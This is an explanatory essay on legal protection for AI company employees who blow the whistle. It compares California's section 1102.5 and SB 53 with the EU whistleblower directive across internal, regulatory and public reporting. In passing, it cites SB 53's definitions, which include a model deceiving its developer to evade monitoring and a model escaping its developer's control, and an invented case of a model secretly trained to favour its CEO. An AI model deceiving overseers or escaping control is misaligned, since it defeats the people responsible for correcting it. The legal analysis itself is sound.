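# Reporting inside, to regulators or in public: how the order affects legal protection for AI company staff

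## How disclosure laws treat reports to the employer, an authority and the public

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing or danger that a person learned of through their work. Many countries forbid employers to punish people for it, but this protection can depend on who receives the disclosure. An employee may have strong legal protection for taking a set of facts to a regulator but none for taking the same facts to a newspaper.

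*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) observes that the people who helped create an AI model are often the only ones able to identify its risks. Most of the laws that might protect those people predate modern AI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that the United States has no single federal whistleblower law. Private-sector workers there depend on a patchwork of statutes that mostly cover specific kinds of wrongdoing.

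### The three audiences

An internal report goes to the employer. *Protecting Whistle-blowers* (2025), a toolkit for legislators from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, lists possible recipients including direct supervisors, compliance officers, internal auditors, the human resources department and dedicated hotlines. It also counts what employees tell a manager as part of their ordinary duties as internal reporting. So a safety tester at an AI company whose job includes passing bad results to managers may be making an internal report without thinking of it as one. The toolkit's model law gives the employer seven days to acknowledge a report and up to three months after that to tell the person who made it what it has done or plans to do.

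A report to an authority goes to a regulator, a law enforcement agency or another public body. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which sets minimum whistleblower rules for the member states, calls this external reporting. Laws differ on which bodies count. Under the directive, they are mainly the national authorities that each state designates to receive reports. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate fraud whose whistleblower section is in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, also lists any member of Congress. Some authorities actively seek reports. In September 2026, New York's attorney general urged workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal, anonymously if they wished, according to the local news article *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

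A public disclosure makes the information available to everyone, through the press, a website or an open letter. UNODC also counts disclosures to civil society organisations as public. It found that people tend to go public when they distrust the institutions, or think that only public attention will make anyone take them seriously. Some also do it to protect themselves, because publicity exposes threats against them.

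### What protection means

Several of the leading AI companies are based in California. Under the California Labor Code's *Section 2922* (2024), either side may end a job that has no fixed term by giving notice to the other. Lawyers call this at-will employment, and it means the employer needs no good reason to dismiss someone. A whistleblower law makes one exception. The company may still dismiss an engineer to cut costs, or for no reason at all, but not for making a protected disclosure.

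A protected disclosure is one for which the law forbids retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, threats or other punishment. The law usually can't prevent a company from locking an engineer out of the building the same day, but it allows the engineer to bring a claim afterwards.

Sarbanes-Oxley shows the usual pattern of a filing deadline followed by remedies. Under the U.S. Code, an employee has 180 days to file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor, and may sue in federal court if the Secretary has issued no final decision within 180 days of the filing. An employee who wins gets the job back with the same seniority, back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. The *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart* (2024) from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, compares such laws in the same order, listing the days allowed for filing and then the remedies available.

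Winning a retaliation case depends on showing why the employer acted, but UNODC calls evidence of motive "often difficult or impossible to obtain". Many laws therefore lighten the employee's burden of proof. Federal civil servants in the United States need to show only that the disclosure was a contributing factor in the punishment, as Balser explains in a 2024 overview for Congress, *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)*. The European Union's directive goes further by presuming retaliation once the employee has established that they made a disclosure and then suffered some harm. The employer then has to prove that it had justified grounds.

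Fewer laws protect employees before a case is decided. One is California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models. Its text, which FindLaw reproduces, allows a court to grant a temporary injunction while the case is pending, and the employer cannot suspend that order by appealing. The EU directive also calls for interim relief. But someone has to go to court first, and in California the employee must show reasonable cause to believe that a violation has already occurred.

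Technology companies commonly ask staff to sign confidentiality agreements (also called non-disclosure agreements), and some add a promise not to criticise the company. Someone who breaks one of these agreements risks a lawsuit as well as dismissal, and may be sued even after leaving. Bullock and Arnold think a court might well refuse to enforce such a contract against a genuine whistleblower, but that the threat of a suit can still keep people quiet. The second point seems right, because few employees want to go to court to find out whether their contract was valid.

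Legislators have responded by making the contracts ineffective. Employees cannot sign away their rights under Sarbanes-Oxley, and the EU directive also frees them from liability for breaking a duty of secrecy if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the wrongdoing. But these rules cover only disclosures that the law protects. If a law protects reports to the attorney general but not to a newspaper, the confidentiality agreement still applies to disclosures to the newspaper.

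Employees seldom have all the facts, so most of these laws do not require them to be right. The laws usually require only that the employee's belief was reasonable given the facts they had. Sarbanes-Oxley covers conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" to be a violation, and California's general whistleblower law, the California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024), similarly requires "reasonable cause to believe". An engineer who misreads a training log keeps the protection if they had good grounds for the reading, but not if they forged the log.

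Some countries require "good faith" instead. Several governments told UNODC that this had led to scrutiny of the whistleblower's motives when the point was whether the information was credible. The toolkit's model law tells courts to disregard motive.

### What, to whom and in what order

Whistleblowing raises three separate questions that people often confuse: what a person may report, to whom, and in what order. A disclosure can satisfy a law on two of them and fail on the third.

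The subject of the report is often the weak point in an AI employee's claim to legal protection. Many laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, and much of what worries people who work on AI may be legal. In a hypothetical from Bullock and Arnold, a routine safety evaluation reveals that a new model, with some coaxing, will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, publicly misstates the test results and releases the model. It is uncertain whether any of this breaks the law. An employee who followed every required step and quietly took the results to the right government agency might therefore have no remedy if the company fired them.

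Some laws also protect reports of danger. The law for US federal employees covers reports of any "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Sayidali and colleagues note that most state laws, unlike New York's, do not protect such reports.

Whether a law protects a report to the employer, an authority or the public depends on which recipients the statute names. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, covers these channels separately from the subject of the report and from who counts as a whistleblower. Whether the person counts as a whistleblower can settle a case before the other questions arise, because some laws cover employees but not contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test their models.

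The order of reports affects protection only where a law makes protection for a report to one audience depend on what the person did earlier with another. Many laws have no such condition, so an employee may report to any of the recipients the law lists, in any order or all at once.

### Four designs

Whistleblower laws combine these elements in many ways, but on audience and order most of them resemble one of four designs.

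Some statutes list the people and bodies who may receive a disclosure and let employees choose freely among them. Sarbanes-Oxley lists federal agencies, members of Congress, and supervisors or colleagues with power to investigate. California's Section 1102.5 has a similar list. Neither law requires employees to tell their employer before the government. Neither list includes the press, and reporting to every listed recipient first does not extend protection to a disclosure to the press. LawAI notes that SB 53 likewise gives no explicit protection to public disclosure, even when danger is imminent.

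A tiered law sets stricter conditions for protection as the audience moves from employer to authority to public. A submission to the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, credits the researcher Wim Vandekerckhove with making the three-tier scheme explicit. In testimony to Canadian legislators, recorded on openparliament.ca, the Australian scholar A.J. Brown said the law should automatically protect any reasonable suspicion that an employee raises internally, and any disclosure to a regulator, whether or not the employer heard first. He would protect disclosures to unions, civil society groups and the media only if an earlier report got no adequate response within a reasonable time, or if there was no safe way to make one.

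The conditions that UNODC found to be common are close to Brown's. They include an earlier report that led to no appropriate action, a risk that someone will conceal or destroy evidence, a reasonable fear of retaliation, and an imminent or serious threat to the public interest. Only the first involves waiting for a response to an earlier report. A tiered law of this kind therefore sets an order with exceptions, and the protection for people who depart from that order depends a good deal on how wide the exceptions are. Tiered laws also differ on which reports must meet conditions. The EU directive lets people go straight to an authority and sets conditions only for public disclosure, whereas New York and the United Kingdom set some for reporting outside the employer at all.

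The main argument for tiers is that a mistaken public accusation can do harm. UNODC mentions harm to reputations, ongoing investigations and national security. Bullock and Arnold worry that, in the AI industry, too broad a law might let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors. People disagree most about the public tier. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Internal, regulatory, and external reporting channels*, witnesses to an Australian inquiry strongly favoured consistent protection across sectors for internal reports and reports to regulators, but their views differed on reports to the media and other outside recipients.

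Other laws protect employees only once they have reported to an authority. The leading example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010. In *Digital Realty Trust v Somers*, the Supreme Court held that employees who report securities violations only inside the company are not whistleblowers under the act, and so cannot use its protection against retaliation. Andreadakis and Kafteranis (2025), in *Internal Whistleblowing in the US after Digital Realty Trust v Somers*, consider this an accurate reading of the statute, which they see as favoring reports that help the regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), enforce the law. Contrary to what many employees would expect, someone who tells the compliance office and loses their job before contacting the SEC has no claim under Dodd-Frank.

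Finally, a law can protect a disclosure no matter who receives it. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, quotes the US Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 as covering "any disclosure of information" that a federal employee reasonably believes shows wrongdoing or serious danger. The *Whistleblower Protection Act Fact Sheet* (2024) lists co-workers, Congress, watchdog organisations and the media among the usual audiences. The act makes an exception for information that a statute or an executive order bars from release, which the employee can still take to inspectors general and certain other officials. But the act covers government staff, and private companies build most of the leading AI models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that whistleblower protections are generally stronger in the public sector.

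A tiered law and one that protects reports to every audience can have similar wording. UNODC's model law begins with a sentence that protects any public disclosure, then adds conditions for that protection as optional text. A legislature that uses the model gets a tiered law only if it adopts the conditions.

### Required, encouraged and rewarded orders

Advice to "report internally first" can mean several things. It directly affects legal protection only when it means that the law requires this order, so that a person who skips a step loses protection.

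The European Union's directive tells member states to encourage, rather than require, people to report internally before going to an authority, where the employer can deal with the breach effectively and the person sees no risk of retaliation. Someone who goes directly to the authority keeps full protection. The Council of the EU defended the preference for internal reports by saying that they help to resolve risks early and prevent unjustified damage to reputations.

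A law can also encourage staff to report to an authority by offering payment, without requiring them to report. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the SEC gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines to which their tips contributed, and says it awarded $600 million in 2023. But UNODC reports that in some cases reward schemes led to more retaliation, as employers grew more distrustful of staff who raised issues internally.

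Employers also write their own reporting policies. Microsoft's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lets employees raise concerns through the company's existing channels, anonymously if they like, and promises no retaliation. It does not require employees to use those channels first. Some employers might want to require this, but in California, Section 1102.5 forbids any policy that prevents employees from reporting suspected violations of law to a government agency. That section does not forbid a policy against talking to the press, and an employee who breaks such a policy may give an at-will employer an easy reason for dismissal.

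### An invented example

SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Suppose an engineer at such a company in San Francisco learns on a Monday that the chief executive has secretly had a model trained to favour the executive's own instructions. The model goes to a government customer in ten days.

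## California: a choice between employer and authority, with no express protection for going public

The engineer in this example can rely on two California statutes. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code covers employees in every industry. SB 53 added sections 1107 to 1107.2, which have applied since January 2026 to the companies that build the largest AI models. Both let the engineer choose whether to report to the company or the government, but neither expressly protects speaking to a journalist.

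### Section 1102.5

When California passed section 1102.5 in 1984, it protected only employees who reported to a government or law enforcement agency. Private-sector employees who told only their boss had no protection under it until 2013, when the legislature added recipients inside the company. Liu (2023) traces this history for the California Supreme Court in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc*.

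The current text, as given in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024), protects employees who report to a government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over them, or to a colleague with authority to investigate, discover or correct the violation. It also protects employees who give evidence to a public body holding an inquiry. Because the text joins these recipients with "or", an employee may start with any of them.

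The section covers only violations of a statute, rule or regulation, so it does not cover a danger that breaks no law. LawAI points out that the section also does not cover reports by contractors.

The section also bars an employer from punishing someone because it believes that they "may disclose" information to a listed recipient. If a chief executive learns that an engineer plans to complain to the attorney general and dismisses them before they do, the engineer can still bring a claim. The section also protects employees who refuse to take part in an illegal activity, and employees whose relatives have blown the whistle.

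The provision on trade secrets is more awkward for AI staff. Section 1102.5 does not apply to company rules that keep trade secrets confidential, or to action against employees who break those rules. Much of what an engineer could show an investigator, such as model weights or training code, is probably a trade secret. The company might argue that it dismissed the engineer for handing over the files, not for reporting a crime. That argument would be weaker against an engineer who described the hidden training without taking any files.

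### The two levels of SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) builds on section 1102.5, under which all employees of a frontier developer may still report violations of law, including violations of SB 53 itself. Only a covered employee, meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, may also report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

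| | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 (section 1107.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Any employee | Covered employees of a frontier developer |
| What they may report | A violation of law | A catastrophic danger, even a legal one, or a breach of SB 53's duties |
| Which authorities | Any government or law enforcement agency | The state attorney general or a federal authority |
| Who inside the company | A superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem | A superior, or another covered employee with that authority |
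| Internal report needed first | No | No |
| Press | Not listed | Not listed |

A critical safety incident includes the theft of model weights that leads to death, injury or loss of property, and a loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury. It also includes a case where, outside a test, a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

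It is unclear who counts as responsible for such risks. LawAI thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered. A broad reading of the definition covers everyone who works on information security, because they help prevent the theft of model weights, while a narrow reading might cover only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide, and an engineer who trains models but does not assess their dangers cannot be sure of being covered before speaking up.

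SB 53's own list of authorities is short. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. It also finds it odd that covered employees cannot send a danger report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, where companies must report incidents. Covered employees may use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline.

For everyone else, the value of SB 53 depends on what it makes illegal. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. It must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. It must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A large frontier developer,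 one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also publish a safety framework and comply with it.

These duties turn some broken safety promises into violations that any employee may report. LawAI describes this as the first time employees have been protected for correcting what companies say about their safety frameworks, though the protection covers only corrections made to the authorities. However, a company's failure to report an incident becomes a violation only after the deadline, so an employee who relies on the 15-day rule may have to wait until then.

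### Dangers that break no law

A covered employee who wants to report a legal danger must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. California Legislature defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. All of this harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

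- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

LawAI worries that potential whistleblowers will stay quiet because it is too hard to work out whether a risk meets this threshold. As worded, the threshold excludes a risk of 49 deaths, and it might exclude a risk of hundreds if the deaths came at different times and through separate channels.

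The condition about human oversight matters most for leadership misconduct. If an executive uses the company's model to attack a bank's network, the attack is not a catastrophic risk under the act, however large the damage, because a person is directing it. LawAI reads the definition the same way. But a cyberattack on a bank is a crime, which any employee may report under section 1102.5. The exclusion is more harmful when the company's leaders can plausibly call the misuse legal.

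The secret loyalty in the engineer's case may be misuse of that kind. SB 53 has no rule about models trained to favour one person's instructions. The engineer could argue that such a model evades the control of its user, the government customer, but would still have to connect the model to mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. A federal customer would make the argument harder, because the act excludes lawful activity of the federal government from catastrophic risk and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal body's contract with the developer.

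The engineer would probably do better to identify a law the company may have broken. The company may have misstated the model's risks, departed from its published safety framework or defrauded the customer about what it was buying. If the engineer has reasonable cause to believe any of these happened, section 1102.5 would cover the report, regardless of the engineer's job or how few people the model might hurt.

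### The anonymous internal channel

A large frontier developer must give covered employees a reasonable process for reporting anonymously inside the company. It must send the employee who made the report a monthly update on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, though it need not share a report with an officer or director whom that report accuses. Employees do not have to use this process before they contact the attorney general.

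LawAI considers the quarterly reports the most important feature, because they give the board an accurate view of what worries staff and a way to check on the channel itself. The design looks weaker when the wrongdoers run the company. Under the exception for accused officers, the company doesn't have to inform them of the report, but anyone may still do so. The other officers still receive the report, and some of them may be involved. An employee at a frontier developer with less revenue may have no such channel.

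LawAI expects that companies will often be able to work out who wrote an anonymous report, especially if only a few people can use the channel. No rule explicitly prohibits them from trying. The act also doesn't specify who runs the channel. It could be in-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or an executive who could be the subject of a report.

A covered employee needs only a good-faith belief to use SB 53's reporting channel, but needs reasonable cause for that belief to be protected from retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly founded worry could therefore use the channel as the act intends and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and dismissed them.

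### Telling someone who already knows

Some employees will want to confront the executive first. California's appeal courts had disagreed about whether that counts as a disclosure when the executive already knows the information. The state's Supreme Court settled the question in *Kolla's*. In April 2014, a bartender at an Orange County nightclub complained to the owner about unpaid wages for three shifts. The owner fired her, threatened to report her to the immigration authorities and told her never to return. The Court of Appeal had held that section 1102.5 did not protect her complaint because it told the owner nothing new.

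Liu, writing for a unanimous court, rejected that reading. He reasoned that "disclose" can mean to bring something into the open, even if the listener already knew it. The 2013 amendment protects reports to a person with authority to correct a violation, and the person who committed it is often well placed to do so. Liu added that a rule limited to new information would exclude employees who report a violation knowing that a colleague already has, even though their accounts may corroborate the first report.

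The engineer can therefore confront the chief executive about a suspected violation, or back up a report that colleagues have already made, without losing protection. SB 53 also refers to "disclosing" information, and a court would probably read the word the same way. But the ruling protects the engineer only from punishment. Confronting the executive also reveals that somebody knows, and leaves time to hide the evidence. In an earlier case, in which an assistant sheriff had confronted the county sheriff, the county objected that a wrongdoer may be the person least willing to act. The court replied that this was a matter for the legislature.

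Liu also wrote that section 1102.5 does not cover disagreements that are only about policy choices, discretionary decisions or personal relations. An engineer who thinks the company is releasing a model too soon has to connect that concern to a law to be protected.

### What is left for someone who goes to the press

A federal trial court in California directly considered disclosures to the press in *Erhart v BofI* (2017). BofI, a bank, sued its former employee Charles Erhart for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and Erhart argued that whistleblower laws, including section 1102.5, protected what he did. The court weighed the interest in enforcing the agreement against the public policy of protecting whistleblowers.

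According to *Bank Whistleblower Suits Highlight Limits of Employee Confidentiality Agreements* (2017), the court found that the policy clearly outweighed the agreement for what Erhart told two federal regulators, so BofI could not enforce the agreement against those disclosures. But the court held that "leaks to the media are not protected" under the laws he had cited. Erhart denied any leak. If the evidence at trial showed one, the whistleblower defenses would not protect him from liability for breach of contract. The decision does not bind California's own courts, but it fits the wording of section 1102.5, and an AI company would cite it.

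Suppose the engineer writes to the attorney general, then talks to a journalist, and is later dismissed. The letter is still protected, but the interview could damage the engineer's claim. Once the engineer shows that the letter contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. If the interview was a leak in breach of company policy, the company has an obvious reason to give.

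An employee who goes to the press can also base arguments on other parts of California law. One is the claim for dismissal in violation of public policy, which does not require reporting to a recipient listed in section 1102.5. Justia's *Ferrick v. Santa Clara Univ* describes an employee who lost her job after reporting suspected wrongdoing by her supervisor to the university's management. The trial court dismissed her claim, and the court of appeal revived it.

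That was an internal report. *Green v. Ralee Engineering*, a 1998 case that both Liu and the *Erhart* court cite, may be a better precedent for someone who goes to the press. Section 1102.5 did not then protect the employee, who had reported to his employer, but the California Supreme Court accepted federal aviation regulations as a source of public policy. Someone who went to the press could argue that they too had served an important policy, even though the press is not on the statute's list. That argument would be hard to win because the legislature left the press out both when it revised the list in 2013 and when it wrote a new one for AI in 2025.

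California also forbids employers from making staff keep quiet about their working conditions. In *Marcie Hamilton v. JUUL Labs, Inc* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that this rule, section 232.5, covers disclosures outside the company as well as inside it. Two former employees of Juul, an e-cigarette maker, alleged that executives had told staff not to speak to the press, and not to speak to regulators unless they had no choice. The court let their claims under sections 232.5 and 1102.5 go ahead, but it was ruling on a motion to dismiss and so had to assume the allegations were true.

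Current and former Google employees used the same rule to challenge the company's confidentiality policies. In *Doe v. Google, Inc* (2020), the California Court of Appeal let their challenge proceed, after a lower court had ruled that federal labor law displaced their claims. In a related federal case, Google agreed to post a notice telling staff that they could discuss pay, hours and working conditions with "the press/media". SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, reported that a settlement of the California suit offered around 100,000 employees roughly $20 to $70 each. The settlement still needed court approval at the time.

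These cases help an AI employee who tells a reporter about unsafe offices or punishing hours. They help the engineer much less, because a hidden loyalty in a product is hard to describe as a working condition, and section 232.5 lets employers protect proprietary information.

Sections 1101 and 1102 of the Labor Code also give partial protection, by stopping employers from controlling their employees' political activity, which includes publicly supporting a cause. The *Juul* court found it plausible that the company had broken these sections by requiring staff to get approval for anything they said about it, even in personal conversation. On that reasoning, an engineer who publicly calls for a law against secret loyalties has a better claim than one who publishes the training records. The court also noted that private employees have no recognised constitutional protection against dismissal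 for what they say.

### Reasons for the limits, and the first year

The legislature exempted employees' reports from the state's public records law because it found that they may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The attorney general may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but has no duty to publish them. The concern about sensitive information would apply at least as strongly if an employee gave the same information to a newspaper.

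The *Erhart* court set out the employer's side in more detail. Confidentiality agreements protect trade secrets, customers' personal data and other business information, and the law generally respects promises that people make freely. These legitimate interests explain why a legislature might hesitate to protect every leak, but they are a weaker reason for not protecting public warnings of imminent danger, especially warnings that reveal no technical secrets.

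CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which collects summaries of the successive drafts, shows that an earlier version of the bill protected "an employee" who reported a catastrophic danger, while a later one protected only "a covered employee". The list of people and bodies who could receive reports stayed the same. LawAI sees some benefit in the change, because the people who manage these risks are likely to make better-informed reports. But the narrower wording leaves out other employees who come across something alarming but legal.

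The civil penalty for retaliation under section 1102.5 is at most $10,000 per violation, while a large frontier developer can owe up to $1 million for breaking one of SB 53's other duties. LawAI thinks a fine that small will not deter a company with over $500 million in revenue, though a lawsuit by the employee might. It also warns that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. A covered employee's report of such a danger could therefore lead to no action, even if the employer does not retaliate.

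There is still little evidence of how the rules work in practice. In January 2026 LawAI counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. The list has probably grown since, because training has become faster and costlier. The attorney general's first annual report on covered employees' disclosures, which will be anonymised and combined, is not due until 2027. In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that early choices, such as which companies the law covers, will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

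Counsel Stack's copy of the general statute, *Cal. Labor Code § 1102.5* (2026), lists 2023 as the year it was last amended. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This review does not cover the definitions of a covered employee and a catastrophic risk, so changing them would take a separate decision by the legislature. Congress might also override the act, which gives way to federal law.

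Singer and colleagues report that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, where the bill is SB 315. A state can copy the duties that California places on companies without copying its whistleblower rules, so employees in Illinois might not be protected for reporting to the same recipients.

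## European Union: when a public disclosure is protected without earlier reports

An employee in the European Union can take information to the press and keep legal protection, which neither California statute expressly allows. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) protects a public disclosure that meets any one of several conditions, only one of which requires an earlier report. The others depend on what the person had reasonable grounds to believe when they spoke, so an AI company employee might meet one of them on the day they discover the problem.

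The directive also covers far more people than SB 53. Article 4 includes contractors' staff, self-employed workers, shareholders, board members, trainees, former employees and job applicants, provided they learned of the breach through work. A tester an AI company hires for a month has the same protection as a permanent engineer.

Under Article 6, all of these people need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and falls within the directive's scope. They must also report internally, report to an authority, or make a public disclosure that satisfies Article 15. People who act anonymously keep their protection if someone later identifies them.

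### Choosing between the employer and an authority

Article 7 of the directive encourages reporting internally first when the company can respond effectively and there is no risk of retaliation. Those conditions are unlikely to hold when the company's leaders are responsible for the breach.

Private companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel. Article 9 requires an impartial person or department to follow up on reports, but the employer chooses who that is, and there is no separate procedure for reports about the chief executive.

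Article 10 lets people report to an authority directly or after reporting internally. Article 6 gives the same protection to people who report to an EU body. This matters for AI staff because the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, is part of the European Commission.

Articles 9 and 11 set deadlines for employers and national authorities. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) describes similar commitments by the AI Office.

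| | Employer | National authority | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the report | Within 7 days | Within 7 days | Within 7 working days |
| Says whether it can handle the case | No set time | No set time | Within 14 working days |
| Gives feedback | Within 3 months of acknowledgement | Within 3 months, or 6 in justified cases | Within 3 months, or 6 in exceptional cases |

None of these deadlines requires anyone to stop the breach. Feedback means telling the person who reported what action the recipient has taken or plans to take, and why. A company could comply by writing after three months that it intends to open an enquiry. If a dangerous model is due for release within weeks, even a reply that meets the deadline could come too late.

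### How Parliament removed the compulsory internal report

The free choice in Article 10 was the last difficult issue in the negotiations. According to *Agreement on the whistleblower directive* by Eurocadres, a trade union body for professionals and managers, both the Commission and the Council wanted to require people to report internally first.

Employers agreed with the Council that internal reports resolve problems early and protect reputations. A member of the European Parliament quoted in Le Taurillon's *Whistleblower protection* said that France, reflecting the views of the employers' federation Medef, had pressed for reporting through the company's own channel. France wanted European law to copy its existing whistleblower law.

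Supporters of a free choice of reporting channel doubted that the people in charge would always act on a report. Jean-Marie Cavada, another member of the Parliament, warned that administrations and states may try to hide information about health, the environment or security. In February 2019, 81 organisations signed an open letter urging the Council to accept the Parliament's position on reporting channels.

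The Parliament's legal affairs committee had settled that position the previous November. Talks with the Council began on 29 January 2019. On 6 March, according to the Council of the EU, the member states' representatives agreed to give their negotiators more flexibility on reporting channels. The two sides reached a deal at the final meeting on 11 March. Virginie Rozière, who led the Parliament's work on the directive, called it a victory won despite resistance from some member states, according to WhistleblowerProtection.EU's *JURI unanimously accepts trilogue’s whistleblower protection deal*. The full Parliament approved the deal in April by 591 votes to 29, with 33 abstentions, Agence Europe reported.

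The Council's argument is reasonable when a manager can correct an unintended mistake. It is much weaker when the directors ordered the wrongdoing, because a compulsory internal report then mainly warns them.

The negotiators also changed the rules on going public. The Commission's 2018 draft protected people who had reported "internally and/or externally" without result (Ó Fathaigh, 2018, *European Commission*). The final text is stricter in that it requires a report to an authority, whether or not the person also told the employer. An employee whose company ignores an internal report therefore cannot rely on that failure alone to justify going to a newspaper.

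The draft also had exceptions for urgent cases, but they applied only if the person could not reasonably have been expected to use the other channels. The final wording instead requires the person to have had reasonable grounds to believe that the danger, or the problem with reporting to an authority, existed.

### When a report brings no appropriate action

Article 15 protects a public disclosure if the person has already reported to an authority and no appropriate action followed within the time allowed for feedback. The wait before going public is normally three months and can be six.

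The directive does not define "appropriate action". Follow-up can include an internal enquiry, an investigation, a prosecution or closing the case. If an authority opens an investigation, that is probably appropriate action even if the breach continues. Closing the file without looking at the evidence probably is not, though the employer could argue that it is.

It is also unclear whether an employee must keep waiting if the authority refuses to act after ten days. The text refers to action within the full period, so a cautious lawyer might advise waiting until it ends. An employee with a written refusal could argue that further waiting serves no purpose, or could cite it as evidence of a low prospect of effective action, which is a separate ground for protection with no waiting period.

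### Danger to the public interest

People may go public without an earlier report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach "may constitute an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest". The directive gives an emergency and a risk of irreversible damage as examples. Either an imminent or a manifest danger is enough, and the word "may" means that the person doesn't have to be certain of it.

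Suppose a company is about to publish the weights of a model that failed safety tests on whether it would help with cyberattacks, and the company has skipped a legally required risk assessment. Once others have downloaded the weights, the company cannot recall them. An employee with the test results and the release schedule would have good grounds to fear irreversible damage. The employee's case would be harder to make if the company offered the model only through its own servers, because it could withdraw the model later. It still could not undo an attack that had already happened.

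The danger must come from a breach of EU law. An employee who believes that all advanced AI threatens humanity, but cannot identify a breach, does not meet this condition.

Useful evidence would show both the breach and the urgency. It could include dated test reports, an instruction to remove a safeguard, the planned release date, or a colleague's independent account of the same events. Article 21 protects people from liability for acquiring information unless they committed a separate criminal offence in doing so. An engineer may use documents they could already open at work, but breaking into an executive's email account could lead to prosecution.

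Article 21 also protects the disclosure of trade secrets, if the person had reasonable grounds to believe it was necessary to reveal the breach. That is more generous than California's section 1102.5. But an employee could rarely argue that revealing a failed safety test required publishing the model's weights. Member states must penalise people who knowingly publish false information.

### When reporting to an authority would be risky or futile

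Article 15 also protects people who go public because reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have a low prospect of success. An employee relying on this ground has to explain why the authority was not a safe or useful alternative, so fear of a manager's reaction to an internal report is not enough.

It is unclear what counts as a risk of retaliation. Almost any report to an authority carries some risk that the employer will find out, so if a general fear were enough, almost everyone would meet the condition. A court might apply the directive's words "due to the particular circumstances of the case" to the risk of retaliation as well as to the low prospect of action. An employee would be in a stronger position with specific evidence, such as a threat from an executive, or proof that only two people knew the facts and that the company would immediately know who had reported them.

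The directive gives three examples of a low prospect of effective action: someone may conceal or destroy evidence, the authority may be colluding with the wrongdoer, or the authority may itself be involved in the breach. These examples fit leadership misconduct at an AI company quite well. Executives may be able to delete training logs or retrain a model before an inspector arrives. If a government agency secretly asked the company to change the model, the agency may be able to influence the authority that would investigate.

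An employee who relies on this condition should be able to say what led them to expect concealment. A message ordering the deletion of logs is strong evidence, but the fact that computer files are easy to delete is weak evidence, because it is true of almost every company. If one national authority is colluding, that may not justify going to the press if the employee could have reported to the AI Office instead. The directive does not specify whether a person must consider every available authority.

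### Which AI matters are breaches of EU law

All of these conditions apply only to breaches within the directive's scope. Article 2 covers areas such as product safety, consumer protection, personal data, network security, public procurement and competition. An employee of an AI company could therefore report the unlawful use of customers' data without relying on the AI Act.

Article 5 defines a breach to include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without openly violating it. People may also report breaches that are "very likely to occur", so an employee need not wait until a company releases a non-compliant model. However, the directive does not protect reports of a danger that no EU rule addresses.

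Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to infringements of that act. This extension has applied since 2 August 2026, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text. Before then, according to Pingen, AI staff could rely on the directive only if their reports also concerned a matter it already covered, such as product safety or privacy. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, argued in its commentary *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that the AI Act was itself a product safety law and therefore already covered. That argument now matters only to people who reported before August 2026.

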